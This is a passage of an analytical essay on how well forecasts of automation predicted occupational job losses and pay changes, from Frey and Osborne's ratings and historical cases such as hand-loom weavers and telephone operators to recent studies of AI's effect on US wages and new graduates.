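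In "The Future of Employment", Frey and Osborne suggested that high-risk jobs might become automatable over "perhaps a decade or two", without naming a year. Later writers often turned this into a forecast for 2030 or 2033. Employment data can test whether the occupations Frey and Osborne rated riskier did worse than the others, but can't show that computers were technically unable to do the work.

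On that test, the ratings did fairly well. Atalay found that they explained 18.5 percent of the variation in growth between 2010 and 2019, compared with 25.6 percent for the BLS projections and 6.5 percent for a measure of how easily employers could move the work abroad. Combining the ratings with the BLS projections raised the share to 33.9 percent. But Atalay chose the weights on the two forecasts after seeing the results, so a forecaster in 2010 could not have done quite so well.

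The same estimates show little change in the number of jobs, even for an occupation with a probability of 100 percent. Such an occupation would have lost about 12 percent of its share of the workforce by 2019. But total employment grew about 15 percent over those nine years, from 141.9 million to 162.8 million according to BLS, so the occupation would have had almost exactly as many jobs as before (0.88 × 1.15 = 1.01).

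The economists Michael Coelli and Jeff Borland, who describe their results in The Conversation's *Should we believe headlines*, compared Frey and Osborne's ratings with an older idea, that computers mainly replace routine work. The older idea better explained changes in US employment by occupation from 2013 to 2018, and adding the ratings did not improve the explanation. Employment nearly doubled in personal care, which Frey and Osborne had rated as high risk.

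This is compatible with Atalay's finding that the ratings improve on the BLS projections. He found a correlation of 0.79 between the ratings and a measure of routine work, so the ratings may have been useful largely because they captured information economists already had. A forecasting record based on routine work gives little evidence of how well anyone can predict AI's automation of writing or programming.

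Michael Handel has run two other tests. In a 2022 article for BLS, he listed occupations that widely cited writers on automation had given as examples of jobs at risk. He compared their growth in 1999–2009 and 2008–18 with the official projections for 2008–18 and 2019–29. If robots and AI affected jobs more than earlier computing did, these occupations should have begun to shrink faster. Handel found little sign of this.

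Handel (2026) checked the prediction of mass job loss and the BLS projections against employment from 2010 to 2023. He concluded that the data strongly supported BLS's expectation of gradual change. But his data end about a year after ChatGPT came out, so they cover almost none of the period in which AI could write software or work as an agent.

Slow productivity growth is also hard to reconcile with automation on the predicted scale, whatever happened to the displaced workers. If machines had taken over 47 percent of jobs in 20 years while output stayed the same, output per worker would have risen by 89 percent (1 / 0.53 = 1.89), or about 3.2 percent a year. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called productivity growth since 2013 "anemic at best" in *Oops the predicted 47 percent of job loss from AI didn't happen* (2022).

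Frey and Osborne have responded to such comparisons by arguing that BLS projections lag behind technology. Telemarketing is an example that supports their argument. They gave it a 99 percent probability of being automatable, among the highest of any occupation, while BLS had projected in 2010 that it would grow by 7 percent over the decade. By 2020, the number of telemarketers had fallen by almost half. But one success out of 702 ratings is weak evidence, and computers did not necessarily cause the decline, since employers can also move call centers abroad.

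### Forecasts about single occupations

Forecasts about particular occupations are easier to understand than averages, but people tend to remember the ones that failed badly. The cases in the table therefore help show how forecasts go wrong, but are a poor basis for estimating how often they do.

| Occupation | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Photographic process workers | BLS: 23.6% fewer jobs from 2004 to 2014 | 67% fewer, from 86,300 to 28,800 |
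| Telemarketers | BLS: 7% more jobs from 2010 to 2020 | Almost 50% fewer |
| Heavy truck drivers | Various commentators in the 2010s: self-driving trucks would soon replace drivers | About 30% more jobs, from 1.7 million in 2012 to 2.2 million in 2023 |
| Radiologists | Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten | 28,200 jobs in 2024, and BLS expected 2.7% more by 2034 |

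Machovec and colleagues cite the photography case as an example of a successful adjustment. In 2004, employment data did not yet show a decline in jobs developing film and making prints. BLS projected one anyway, because customers were already buying digital cameras and digital photographs do not need developing. Employment did decline, but by far more than BLS projected. Assuming a steady yearly rate, the projection implied a loss of about 8 percent of jobs in the first three years, while the actual ten-year decline implies a loss of 28 percent over the same three years.

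BLS decided not to adjust its projection for truck drivers because its staff thought that regulation and public safety concerns would delay self-driving trucks. As of early 2025, the trucks had not meaningfully affected employment. Others were much more optimistic about the technology, such as Google cofounder Sergey Brin, who predicted in 2012 that self-driving cars would be widely available within five years.

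The two cases suggest that forecasters can look at whether a technology is already in use and whether it removes the need for the work. Digital cameras were on sale, worked reliably and removed that need. Self-driving trucks were still in development and needed permission to use public roads. Programmers already use AI coding tools widely, but these tools do not remove the need for software and could increase the amount customers buy.

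Forecasters also exaggerated how many drivers were at risk. Some estimates counted 3 million workers, including people who deliver and sell goods on local routes. Handel points out that only 1.7 million of the 3 million drove heavy trucks, and that some of those, such as cement truck drivers, did not work on the long highway routes that suit self-driving vehicles best.

Hinton's 2016 forecast was about what AI could do, but he concluded from it that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Even his longer limit of ten years has now passed, and the occupation still exists. BLS expects AI to make radiologists more efficient, but expects growing demand for healthcare to offset this.

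CCIA, a technology trade group with an interest in reassuring people about automation, cites the older case of bank tellers alongside radiology. The number of tellers did not collapse after banks installed cash machines widely in the 1970s and 1980s, though many people had expected the machines to eliminate them. A forecaster who predicted their decline in 1980 would have been wrong for decades. The occupation did eventually begin to shrink, perhaps because customers had moved to online banking, and The Indicator from Planet Money reports that tellers are now near the bottom of the BLS list for future growth.

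Government forecasters have also been too slow to foresee an occupation's collapse. In the official handbook in the 1940s, they accepted that telegraph operator jobs were in long-term decline but expected the decline to be too gradual to cause heavy, prolonged layoffs. The occupation has since almost disappeared.

Customer service representatives may become a similar case. BLS projected that their employment would fall 5.5 percent from 2024 to 2034. The Daily Herald reports that it fell 4.8 percent, or 130,180 jobs, in the year to May 2025 alone. The two figures come from slightly different counts, and the one-year change is approximate because each survey estimate pools three years of answers. Still, the occupation may already have lost most of the jobs that BLS expected it to lose by 2034.

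Employment fell much less across all the occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports a 0.2 percent fall over the same year for this group of 18 occupations, which includes customer service representatives, while total employment rose 0.8 percent. Some types of secretaries and salespeople also lost many jobs, but the number of medical secretaries and assistants grew quickly.

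### Which mistakes were most common

Forecasters most often got the size of the change wrong. In an older check, BLS sorted 338 occupations into six categories, from growth much faster than average to decline. Only 87 ended up in the category it had projected, and another 100 were one category away. The remaining 151, or 45 percent, were two or more away. Only 12 were complete reversals, in which BLS expected very fast growth and the occupation shrank, or expected decline and it grew very fast.

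The next most common mistake was choosing the wrong occupations. BLS correctly predicted whether an occupation would grow faster than the economy 52 percent of the time for 2008–18, and it reports 58 percent for 2004–14. Random guessing would be right about half the time. For groups of occupations, BLS was right 67 percent of the time for 2012–22. Forecasting relative pay also requires comparing occupations, so this record is more worrying for pay forecasts than BLS's 77 to 86 percent accuracy on direction.

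Forecasts got the direction of change wrong less often overall, but declines were harder to predict than growth. BLS projected that two of the 22 major occupational groups would lose jobs between 2014 and 2024, and four did. It therefore missed at least half of the declines, even though it predicted direction unusually well overall in that period.

Nobody can count timing errors in the same way, because BLS publishes a figure only for the final year. The famous warnings about technology usually erred by expecting the change too early. That error can be minor over ten years, but it can ruin a three-year forecast. If an occupation shrinks at the forecast rate of 6.7 percent a year but the decline starts two years late, it will have lost 43 percent of its jobs after ten years instead of the predicted 50 percent. After three years, it will have lost 7 percent instead of 19 percent.

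## What happened to pay in occupations that declined or were expected to

The number of US telemarketers fell 51 percent between 2019 and 2024, but the average pay of those who remained rose 22 percent. Frey and Osborne had rated telemarketing as almost certain to be automatable. Anyone who took that rating to mean that both jobs and pay in dollars would fall would have been right only about jobs.

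### Pay in occupations rated as risky

In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) made the same comparison for 70 occupations. They started with the 40 occupations that scored highest and the 40 that scored lowest in Microsoft's study of Copilot conversations, and kept those they could match to Frey and Osborne's ratings. The job and wage data come from OEWS.

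| Frey and Osborne's rating | Occupations | Average change in jobs | Average change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 36 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate risk | 18 | −6% | +21% |
| Low risk | 16 | +8% | +22% |

Before adjusting for inflation, pay rose in all 70 occupations. The smallest rise was 7 percent, for statistical assistants, whose employment fell by 40 percent.

Consumer prices rose about 23 percent over the five years, which removed most of these gains. Average real pay rose 2.4 percent in the high-risk group (1.26 / 1.23 = 1.024), but fell 1.6 percent in the moderate-risk group and 0.8 percent in the low-risk group. Telemarketers' real pay fell by about 1 percent.

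The high-risk average also depends on one unusual occupation. Frey and Osborne gave people who work as models a 98 percent probability of automation, but their number rose 131 percent and their pay rose 124 percent. Without them, average pay in the high-risk group rose 23 percent, as much as prices did, and the number of jobs fell 6 percent. In the low-risk group, journalists' pay rose 70 percent, and without them the group's average pay rose 19 percent.

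Every occupation counts equally in these averages, so dredge operators count as much as customer service representatives, who hold more than 2 million jobs. The 70 occupations were chosen for their extreme AI scores, which leaves out most of the workforce, including computer programmers and software developers. The period also includes the pandemic and the labor shortages that followed it. Pay rose 36 percent for dishwashers and 33 percent for restaurant hosts, both rated as high risk, and Broady and colleagues suggest that employers may have raised wages to fill hard-to-staff jobs.

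In the same figures, knowing in advance which occupations would lose jobs would have been almost no help in predicting where real pay would fall. Of the 40 that lost jobs, 21 had pay rises of 22 percent or less, so their real pay fell. Real pay also fell in 17 of the 30 that did not lose jobs. The correlation between the change in jobs and the change in pay is −0.05 without the occupation of models and 0.44 with it, which shows how easily one occupation can create an apparent link.

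AI can explain little of this, because the 2024 wage estimates include survey answers from as early as November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Pay rose about 22 percent in the occupations with the highest AI scores and 25 percent in those with the lowest. Interpreters and translators had the highest score, and their employment fell 9 percent while their real pay fell about 7 percent.

Falling demand could have harmed telemarketers even though average pay was stable. Broady and colleagues point out that changes in the mix of workers may have raised the average. The average also excludes people who lost telemarketing jobs and now earn less doing something else.

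### What decline costs the people in an occupation

*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by following individuals. It used Swedish government records on about 877,000 people who were employed and aged 25 to 36 in 1985, and added up what each earned from 1986 to 2013, whatever job they held.

A Swedish occupation counted as declining if employment in the matching US occupation fell by more than 25 percent between 1984 and 2016. The US categories were detailed enough to separate typists, whose numbers fell sharply, from secretaries, whose numbers grew. About 13 percent of Swedish employees worked in declining occupations in 1985.

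People in these occupations had less education than other workers, so they might have earned less anyway. Edin and colleagues therefore compared them with other workers of the same sex, age, education, county and 1985 earnings. Men in the two groups then had similar scores on military enlistment tests, which suggests that the comparison is fair.

Workers who started in declining occupations earned about 5 percent less over the 28 years than similar workers elsewhere. The loss was only about 2 percent when Edin and colleagues compared them with similar workers who were also in similar occupations and industries. Employment in the declining occupations fell by about a third relative to others in the first comparison, and by about a fifth in the second. Workers lost roughly 1 percent of their cumulative earnings for every 10 percent fall in their occupation's relative employment.

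Workers in the bottom third of their occupation's pay in 1985 lost the most, at 8 to 11 percent of their cumulative earnings. They also spent about 63 more days unemployed between 1992 and 2013 than similar workers in other occupations.

Workers limited their losses partly by leaving declining occupations. Only 29 percent of the whole sample were in the same occupation in 2013 as in 1985, and workers who started in a declining occupation were 11 percentage points less likely to be than similar workers who started in other occupations. Those who stayed in a declining occupation did not do significantly worse than those who left, perhaps because so many people left that it supported the pay of those who remained.

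The losses also took a long time to appear. The comparison of similar occupations and industries shows none in the first five to ten years. The broader comparison shows early losses, but it may slightly overstate the losses because some differences between the workers remain. So even a forecaster in 1985 who knew exactly which occupations would shrink by 2016 would probably have been wrong to predict losses for their workers by 1988.

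These are losses relative to other workers. Median real wages in Sweden grew about 1.8 percent a year, so someone could lose 5 percent relative to their peers and still be much better off than in 1985. Strong unions and public retraining programs may have limited the losses, although an earlier version of the study found similarly modest losses in the United States, with less precise estimates. Edin and colleagues warn that rapid progress in machine learning could do more damage. The declines they studied were slow enough for employers to manage partly through retirements and reduced hiring.

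### Telephone operators

The automation of telephone exchanges was much more abrupt. In the 1920s and 1930s, US telephone companies, mainly AT&T, replaced operators' switchboards with equipment that let callers dial numbers themselves. The final changeover in each exchange took only a few minutes. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) found that the number of young women working as operators in a city then fell by 50 to 80 percent.

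AT&T had predicted the size of this loss well. In records from the 1910s, it projected up to 70 to 80 percent fewer operators in large cities. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, so a well-informed person could have predicted the job losses in a given city about three years ahead.

Predicting when the whole country would switch was much harder. Inventors had an automatic system in the early 1890s, but AT&T only began adopting one in 1919 and finished in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay to how closely the operators' work was tied to nearly everything else the company did. AT&T had to adapt both its organization and the equipment before the two could work together.

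Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 of the operators from one census to the next. Most women changed their surname when they married, so the researchers relied on family trees from a genealogy website. They compared operators in cities that automated with operators in cities that did not, and with other working women from the same neighborhoods.

Ten years later, operators in cities that had automated were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. About one in ten of those still working had ended up in a lower-paying occupation as a result.

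The census did not collect data on income until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross assigned each woman the 1940 median earnings of women in her occupation. By this measure, pay fell 5 percent for operators whose city had automated and rose 8 percent for operators elsewhere. The measure changes only when a woman changes occupation, such as from operator to waitress, so it misses any pay cut for women who remained operators.

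The estimates therefore show that automation harmed the operators, but not whether the occupation's pay fell. Pay may even have risen, because the remaining work, such as long-distance and emergency calls, required more experienced staff. Younger women who would once have become operators were as likely to have jobs as before. Many became typists, secretaries or restaurant workers, at similar or slightly lower wages.

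### Hand-loom weavers

The best-known collapse in an occupation's pay, that of Britain's hand-loom weavers, happened while employment was growing. The weavers wove cotton yarn into cloth, mostly at home. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, describe their history using wage and employment estimates that Wood compiled in 1910 and power-loom counts from the period.

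| Year | Average weekly pay | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240 pence | 184,000 | Very few |
| 1820 | 99 pence | 240,000 | 14,150 |
| 1830 | 75 pence | About 240,000 | About 100,000 (1833) |

Weavers' weekly pay fell 59 percent in the 14 years to 1820, equivalent to a steady fall of about 17 percent every three years. Over the full 24 years, it fell 69 percent. Adjusted for inflation with a price index by the economic historian Robert Allen, pay also more than halved by 1820. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought an average of 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–25.

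Merchants paid weavers by the piece. Weavers reportedly worked four days a week in the 1780s and 1790s, but six days a week, for 14 to 16 hours a day, by the 1830s. Weekly earnings therefore understate the fall in pay for a given amount of work. Some of this evidence comes from inquiries prompted by weavers' petitions for help, so the weavers had a reason to exaggerate. But observers with no sympathy for them also described their poverty.

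Power looms cannot easily explain the whole fall. Piece rates for muslin in Bolton were already falling after 1800, when almost all weaving was still done by hand. Even in 1820, there were 17 hand-loom weavers for every power loom. New weavers entering the trade probably caused much of the early fall. Machine spinning had made yarn cheap and weaving profitable, and weaving was easy to learn and required little equipment. The number of weavers more than doubled, from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820.

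Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the power loom, which better explains why pay never recovered. The first power looms were hardly faster than hand looms, but by the mid-1820s they were up to seven and a half times as fast.

Weavers had few other jobs to move to. Factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, often women and children, and no other nearby industry was growing fast enough to hire the weavers. Some weavers also preferred low pay at home to factory discipline.

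The economist David Ricardo failed to recognize the problem while it was happening. In 1819, he told Parliament that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour", although weaving families in two Lancashire towns had lost half their weekly earnings in the previous five years. He had changed his mind by 1821. Experience probably misled him, because weaving had absorbed the spinners displaced by machines a generation earlier. A forecast that used that episode as its base rate would have been too optimistic about weavers.

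### Taxi drivers after Uber

Taxi drivers' pay fell less but much faster. Berger, Chen and Frey (2018) found in *Drivers of disruption?* that after Uber arrived in a US city, the earnings of existing taxi drivers there fell about 10 percent relative to those in other cities. Frey also co-wrote the automation ratings.

The study used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in taxi drivers' earnings in cities that gained Uber with the change over the same years in cities that did not yet have it. Comparing taxi drivers with bus and truck drivers, whom Uber did not affect, gave similar results.

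In the 2017 version of the study, which covers the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2009 to 2015, Berger and colleagues analyzed employed and self-employed drivers separately. Hourly earnings fell by up to 10 percent for employed drivers and rose by up to 10 percent for the self-employed, who include many Uber drivers. An average for all drivers could therefore have hidden the loss among employed drivers.

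The hours taxi drivers worked did not fall. The estimates suggest that they rose by about 8 percent overall and by almost 50 percent among the self-employed, though both figures are too imprecise to rule out no change. A forecast of lower relative pay for employed drivers would have been right within a few years, but Uber did not eliminate taxi drivers' jobs in this period.

Uber took over the work of matching drivers with passengers but left the driving to people, which made it easy for new drivers to compete with taxi companies. The number of people who started driving for Uber rose from fewer than 1,000 in January 2013 to almost 40,000 in December 2014. In San Francisco, the average number of rides per taxi fell 65 percent between 2012 and 2014, although no one has established how much of that fall Uber caused.

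### Whether anyone could have seen the falls coming

Weavers and taxi drivers lost pay while new workers were still entering those occupations. In telemarketing and the declining Swedish occupations, many workers left, and the pay of those who remained held up much better. The supply and demand formula predicts this difference and also implies that an influx of new workers lowers pay even if demand is stable.

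The way people are paid also affects how quickly their earnings can fall. Weavers were paid by the piece, so a merchant could cut their pay simply by offering a lower price for the next piece of cloth. Cotton factory workers, who received fixed weekly wages, earned 121 pence in 1806 and 124 pence in 1820, while weavers' pay fell by more than half. Taxi drivers paid from fares earn less as soon as they have fewer passengers.

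Pay can rise even in an occupation that almost anyone can enter. Dishwashers' pay rose 36 percent between 2019 and 2024, when employers were short of staff and workers had plenty of alternatives. The state of the wider economy seems to matter a great deal. The Swedish workers' annual losses were largest during recessions. Feigenbaum and Gross found that automating telephone exchanges reduced young women's employment in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, but not in general. Forecasting pay in a shrinking occupation three years ahead therefore means judging how easy it will be to find other work then, which requires a forecast of the whole economy.

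A careful observer could have seen that weavers' pay was vulnerable, but not when it would fall. Weaving was just as easy to enter in the 1780s and 1790s, when weavers were doing well. The two cases also can't provide a base rate, because nobody has counted the occupations with easy entry and piece rates in which pay held up.

The number of people entering an occupation may be a more useful warning, because it can rise before pay falls. The number of weavers grew 70 percent between 1788 and 1806, before most of the fall in their pay. For occupations exposed to AI, this means checking both how many tasks AI can take over and whether it lets people without the usual training do the work. Freelance translators and programmers who charge by the project resemble the weavers more closely than salaried staff do.

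## Whether AI has lowered pay since 2023

Studies of AI's effect on US pay since 2023 conflict. One finds that real pay in occupations highly exposed to AI fell almost 7 percent behind pay in other occupations. Another finds that it grew faster, and a third finds hardly any difference. The clearest losses are among new graduates in subjects such as computer science, partly because more of them now start out in shops and restaurants.

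### The estimate of a 6.7 percent fall

Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management make the strongest claim that AI has already lowered pay. In February 2026, Slok saw "still no signs of AI in the incoming data" (Fortune, 2026). By July, he and Edlich had found a large effect using Anthropic's observed exposure scores, which came out in March (Edlich and Slok, 2026, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*).

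They matched the scores to OEWS wages for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and adjusted the wages for consumer price inflation. They call an occupation highly exposed if its score is at least 0.5, and only 11 occupations qualify. Customer service representatives make up almost half of the workers in these 11. The other occupations include computer programmers, data entry keyers, market research analysts and financial analysts.

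Their difference-in-differences equation is:

log real wage = occupation effect + year effect + β × exposure × (1 from 2023 onward, 0 before)

The occupation effect removes lasting differences in pay between occupations, and the year effect removes anything that moves pay equally in all of them. β is then the change in exposed occupations' relative pay after ChatGPT came out. Edlich and Slok estimate it at −0.067, with a standard error of 0.018.

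They find no statistically significant change in employment and conclude that employers have captured the gains from AI by holding down wages instead of cutting jobs. But the 95 percent range for employment runs from a fall of about 21 percent to a rise of about 11 percent, so their data are compatible with large job losses.

Edlich and Slok describe the wage result as growth 6.7 percentage points slower, which readers could mistake for a yearly rate. The equation compares average pay in 2023–25 with average pay in 2015–22, periods whose midpoints are five and a half years apart. If pay in exposed occupations had fallen 1.2 percent a year relative to pay in other occupations since 2015, with no change in that trend in 2023, the estimate would be almost the same.

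OEWS responds slowly to changes in pay, which also makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to AI. Each estimate combines six survey rounds. Only one of the six came after ChatGPT's release for the May 2023 figures, compared with three for May 2024 and five for May 2025. Half of the rounds behind the 2023–25 wages therefore predate any possible effect. If all rounds count equally, a measured fall of 6.7 percent requires an immediate relative pay cut of about 13 percent. If the fall built up steadily, it must have reached about 27 percent by May 2025. Employers rarely lower pay that fast, and payroll records show no comparable fall.

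The estimate also depends strangely on the cutoff for high exposure. It shrinks to 1.9 percent with a cutoff of 0.4, and to 1.7 percent with a cutoff of 0.6, where it is no longer statistically significant. Edlich and Slok argue that 6.7 percent lies between these two results, but it is more than three times as large as either.

A likely explanation is that the main estimate uses the exposure score itself, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of dividing occupations into two groups. Edlich and Slok report an estimate for blue-collar occupations, which they couldn't calculate with two groups because none of the 11 is blue-collar. If the main estimate does use the score, 6.7 percent is the predicted difference between an occupation with a score of 1 and one with a score of 0. The 11 occupations average 0.63 and the rest about 0.16, so the predicted difference between them is 0.47 × 6.7, or about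 3 percent.

This reading would also shrink Edlich and Slok's most alarming result, that pay in service occupations fell 24.3 percent, which they warn comes from a small sample. Police officers, one of their examples of service workers, have a score of 0.12, so the predicted effect on their pay would be about 3 percent.

Edlich and Slok also list how much each occupation's real pay changed between 2022 and 2024. On average, it fell 0.9 percent in the 11 highly exposed occupations and rose 0.4 percent across all 321. Weighted by the number of workers, average real pay in the 11 rose 0.8 percent, because customer service representatives gained 2.6 percent.

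Most of the losses were in computing. Real pay fell 3.9 percent on average for programmers, database architects and software testers, while it rose 0.2 percent in the other eight highly exposed occupations. It also fell 1.0 percent on average in 12 computer occupations with lower exposure scores, such as network administrators. Trouble in the technology industry could explain this pattern at least as well as AI.

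### Studies that find rising pay

Vanguard, another investment firm, used Labor Department data and reached the opposite conclusion. According to The Donut (2025), Vanguard found that real wages rose 3.8 percent in occupations highly exposed to AI between the second quarters of 2023 and 2025, compared with 0.7 percent in all other occupations. Employment grew 1.7 percent in the exposed occupations and 0.8 percent in the others.

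The different starting dates may explain much of the conflict with Edlich and Slok. Dishwashers and other low-paid workers received large raises after the pandemic, which makes exposed office jobs look worse in a comparison with 2015–22. A comparison that starts in mid-2023 leaves out many of those raises. But two years is a short period, and a gap of 3 percentage points could easily have other causes.

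J. Scott Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, compared industries instead of occupations. The Dallas Express reports that average weekly pay rose 7.5 percent nationwide between fall 2022 and early 2026, compared with 8.5 percent in the industries most exposed to AI and 16.7 percent in computer systems design.

Davis argues that wages and employment should fall if AI is simply automating jobs. Because wages have risen, he concludes that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from textbooks and makes experience more valuable. He may be right, but average pay in an industry also rises if companies cut support staff and keep their engineers, so his comparison can't show how much an engineer's own pay has changed.

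### Payroll records show fewer young workers and little change in pay

Records that follow individuals avoid this problem. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from the payroll company ADP and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 16 percent in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. In an August 2026 update, they followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month through June 2026.

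The update uses a simpler measure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

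Employers created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, by at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that changes in real base pay differed little by age or exposure to AI. They also looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires, so that a change in the mix of workers would not hide a change in pay. Among those who stayed, pay grew more slowly in more exposed occupations at all ages. Starting pay was not obviously related to exposure for young workers, and it rose slightly faster in more exposed occupations for older workers. All of these differences were small compared with the gap in employment.

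The main weakness is that base pay excludes bonuses, overtime, commissions and equity, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and includes only firms that remained ADP clients throughout the period. In a national household survey, employment of young workers grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, with a range from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. The gap in the ADP data over the same period was 13.2 points. The researchers write in an accompanying note (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) that they do not consider this or any other single study definitive.

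*You're (not) Hired* (2026), by Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau, found a similar pattern in government records on employers and their workers. Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell 12 percent in the most exposed industries in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Young workers' earnings growth in those industries slowed only slightly relative to less exposed industries. These are averages for whole industries, so they would not separately show what happened in an exposed occupation within a less exposed industry.

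### Graduates have lost more than the occupations they trained for

Studies of an occupation omit people who never get into it. To include them, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, followed graduates by college major. They gave each major an exposure score based on the occupations its recent graduates had entered before ChatGPT came out. They linked graduation records to employment records to track graduates into whatever work they found.

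The Census Bureau's summary of *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) reports that initial employment fell 5 percentage points and initial earnings fell 13 percent among graduates from the majors most exposed to AI. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) compares these declines with the effect of graduating into a major recession.

Part of the 13 percent loss came from graduates moving out of well-paid industries, such as information and professional services, and into retail, hotels and restaurants, so the figure does not mean that pay for programmers or any other occupation fell by that much. Suppose 80 of 100 computer science graduates work in software at $80,000 and 20 work in shops at $35,000, so they earn $71,000 on average. If only 60 find software jobs and 40 work in shops, the average falls to $62,000, or about 13 percent less, even though neither job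 pays less than before.

The losses shrink as graduates gain experience and change jobs, but persist through the end of the study period. These losses may matter more to a student choosing a major than the average pay of people already working in the field.

It is less clear how much of the loss AI caused. *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill, 2026) reports that earnings in the most exposed group of majors had already weakened before ChatGPT's release, although they fell much further afterward. The study can't separate AI's effect from that of the downturn in technology hiring that began earlier.

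Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey to compare unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with the same months in earlier years. They found no spike in the rate for recent graduates, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young workers without degrees. These findings held when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

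One study measures earnings and the other measures unemployment. A computer science graduate working in a shop may earn less but is still employed, so earnings can fall without raising the unemployment rate. Fairlie and Wu also looked mainly at graduates as a whole, while the 13 percent loss applies only to the most exposed majors.

### How these results could all be true

| Study | Whose pay | Pay relative to less exposed groups |
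|---|---|---|
| Edlich and Slok | Everyone in an occupation | 6.7% lower, or about 3% if the estimate uses the full score |
| Vanguard | Everyone in an occupation | Grew 3.1 percentage points more |
| Davis | Everyone in an industry | About 1% higher than the national average |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | People who stayed with an employer, and new hires | Little difference in base pay |
| Orr and colleagues | New graduates in any job | 13% lower initial earnings |

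People trying to enter an occupation can suffer large losses while pay stays stable for those already in it. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8 percent of an occupation and earn 60 percent as much as their older colleagues. If their number falls 19 percent and nobody's pay changes, average pay rises by only 0.6 percent. This effect is too small to hide a large pay cut, and far too small to explain the relative gain of almost 9 percent in computer systems design.

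The studies also disagree about which occupations are exposed. Edlich and Slok give software developers a score of only 0.29, which counts as less exposed, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat them as a leading example of exposure. Developers' real pay rose 1.3 percent between 2022 and 2024, while programmers' fell 6.1 percent. An employer that reclassifies its best-paid programmers as developers would contribute to both changes.

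AI may also be raising pay in some exposed occupations and lowering it in others. Edlich and Slok cite an analysis by the accounting firm PwC of more than a billion job postings, which found that wages grew significantly faster in jobs where AI complements expertise than in jobs where it lowers the skill required. This difference fits Autor and Thompson's theory, and an average across all exposed occupations would hide it. But job postings show what employers offer, which may differ from what they pay.

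Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that pay may have changed little because these opposite effects cancel out or because wages are slow to adjust. Slow adjustment would mean that more losses are coming. The slower raises for people who stayed in exposed jobs are some evidence of delayed losses. Young workers' starting pay showed no relationship to exposure, which is evidence against them, but only if employers can change starting pay more easily than other pay. Grigsby and colleagues did not find that they can.

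### What else could have changed pay and hiring

The end of the technology hiring boom is the most obvious alternative explanation to AI. Companies hired heavily during the pandemic and began cutting back before ChatGPT was released. In 2022, a change in US tax law also stopped companies from immediately deducting the full cost of developing software, which may have discouraged hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by removing computer occupations and then technology firms from their data. The gap in young workers' employment was about as large in the first test and only slightly smaller in the second. The technology downturn is therefore a poor explanation for the missing jobs as a whole, but it may explain why the measured pay losses are concentrated in computing.

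Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Brookings describes research that found job postings in occupations exposed to AI had already begun to fall that year, which fits rising rates better than AI. Dallas Fed researchers found that Texas job postings for automatable occupations fell after ChatGPT's release, including at firms that stayed in business throughout. They also found signs that students were choosing different courses, which could reduce the supply of workers and support pay later.

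Tucker estimated that changes in monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment through mid-2025. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, their estimate of the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI only fell from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. But their measure of sensitivity mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on office work.

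Exposed occupations employ more college graduates, and adjusting for this has a larger effect, halving the same gap to about 9 points. The adjustment may remove the effect of disrupted schooling during the pandemic or some other problem affecting graduates, but it may also remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The true figure could therefore be anywhere between the two estimates, or outside them if other causes matter.

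The effects of remote work are also hard to separate from those of AI, because many jobs that can be done from home are exposed to AI. Adjusting for remote work reduces the gap to about 15 points in the ADP data. Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job postings, found that remote work explained much more. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence linking graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 to remote work.

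The job market for young people has problems that began before AI or extend beyond the occupations exposed to it. Employ America, a policy group, argues that graduates had been losing their advantage over other workers for years, and that the majors most exposed to AI do not consistently have the highest unemployment. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young workers both with and without degrees.

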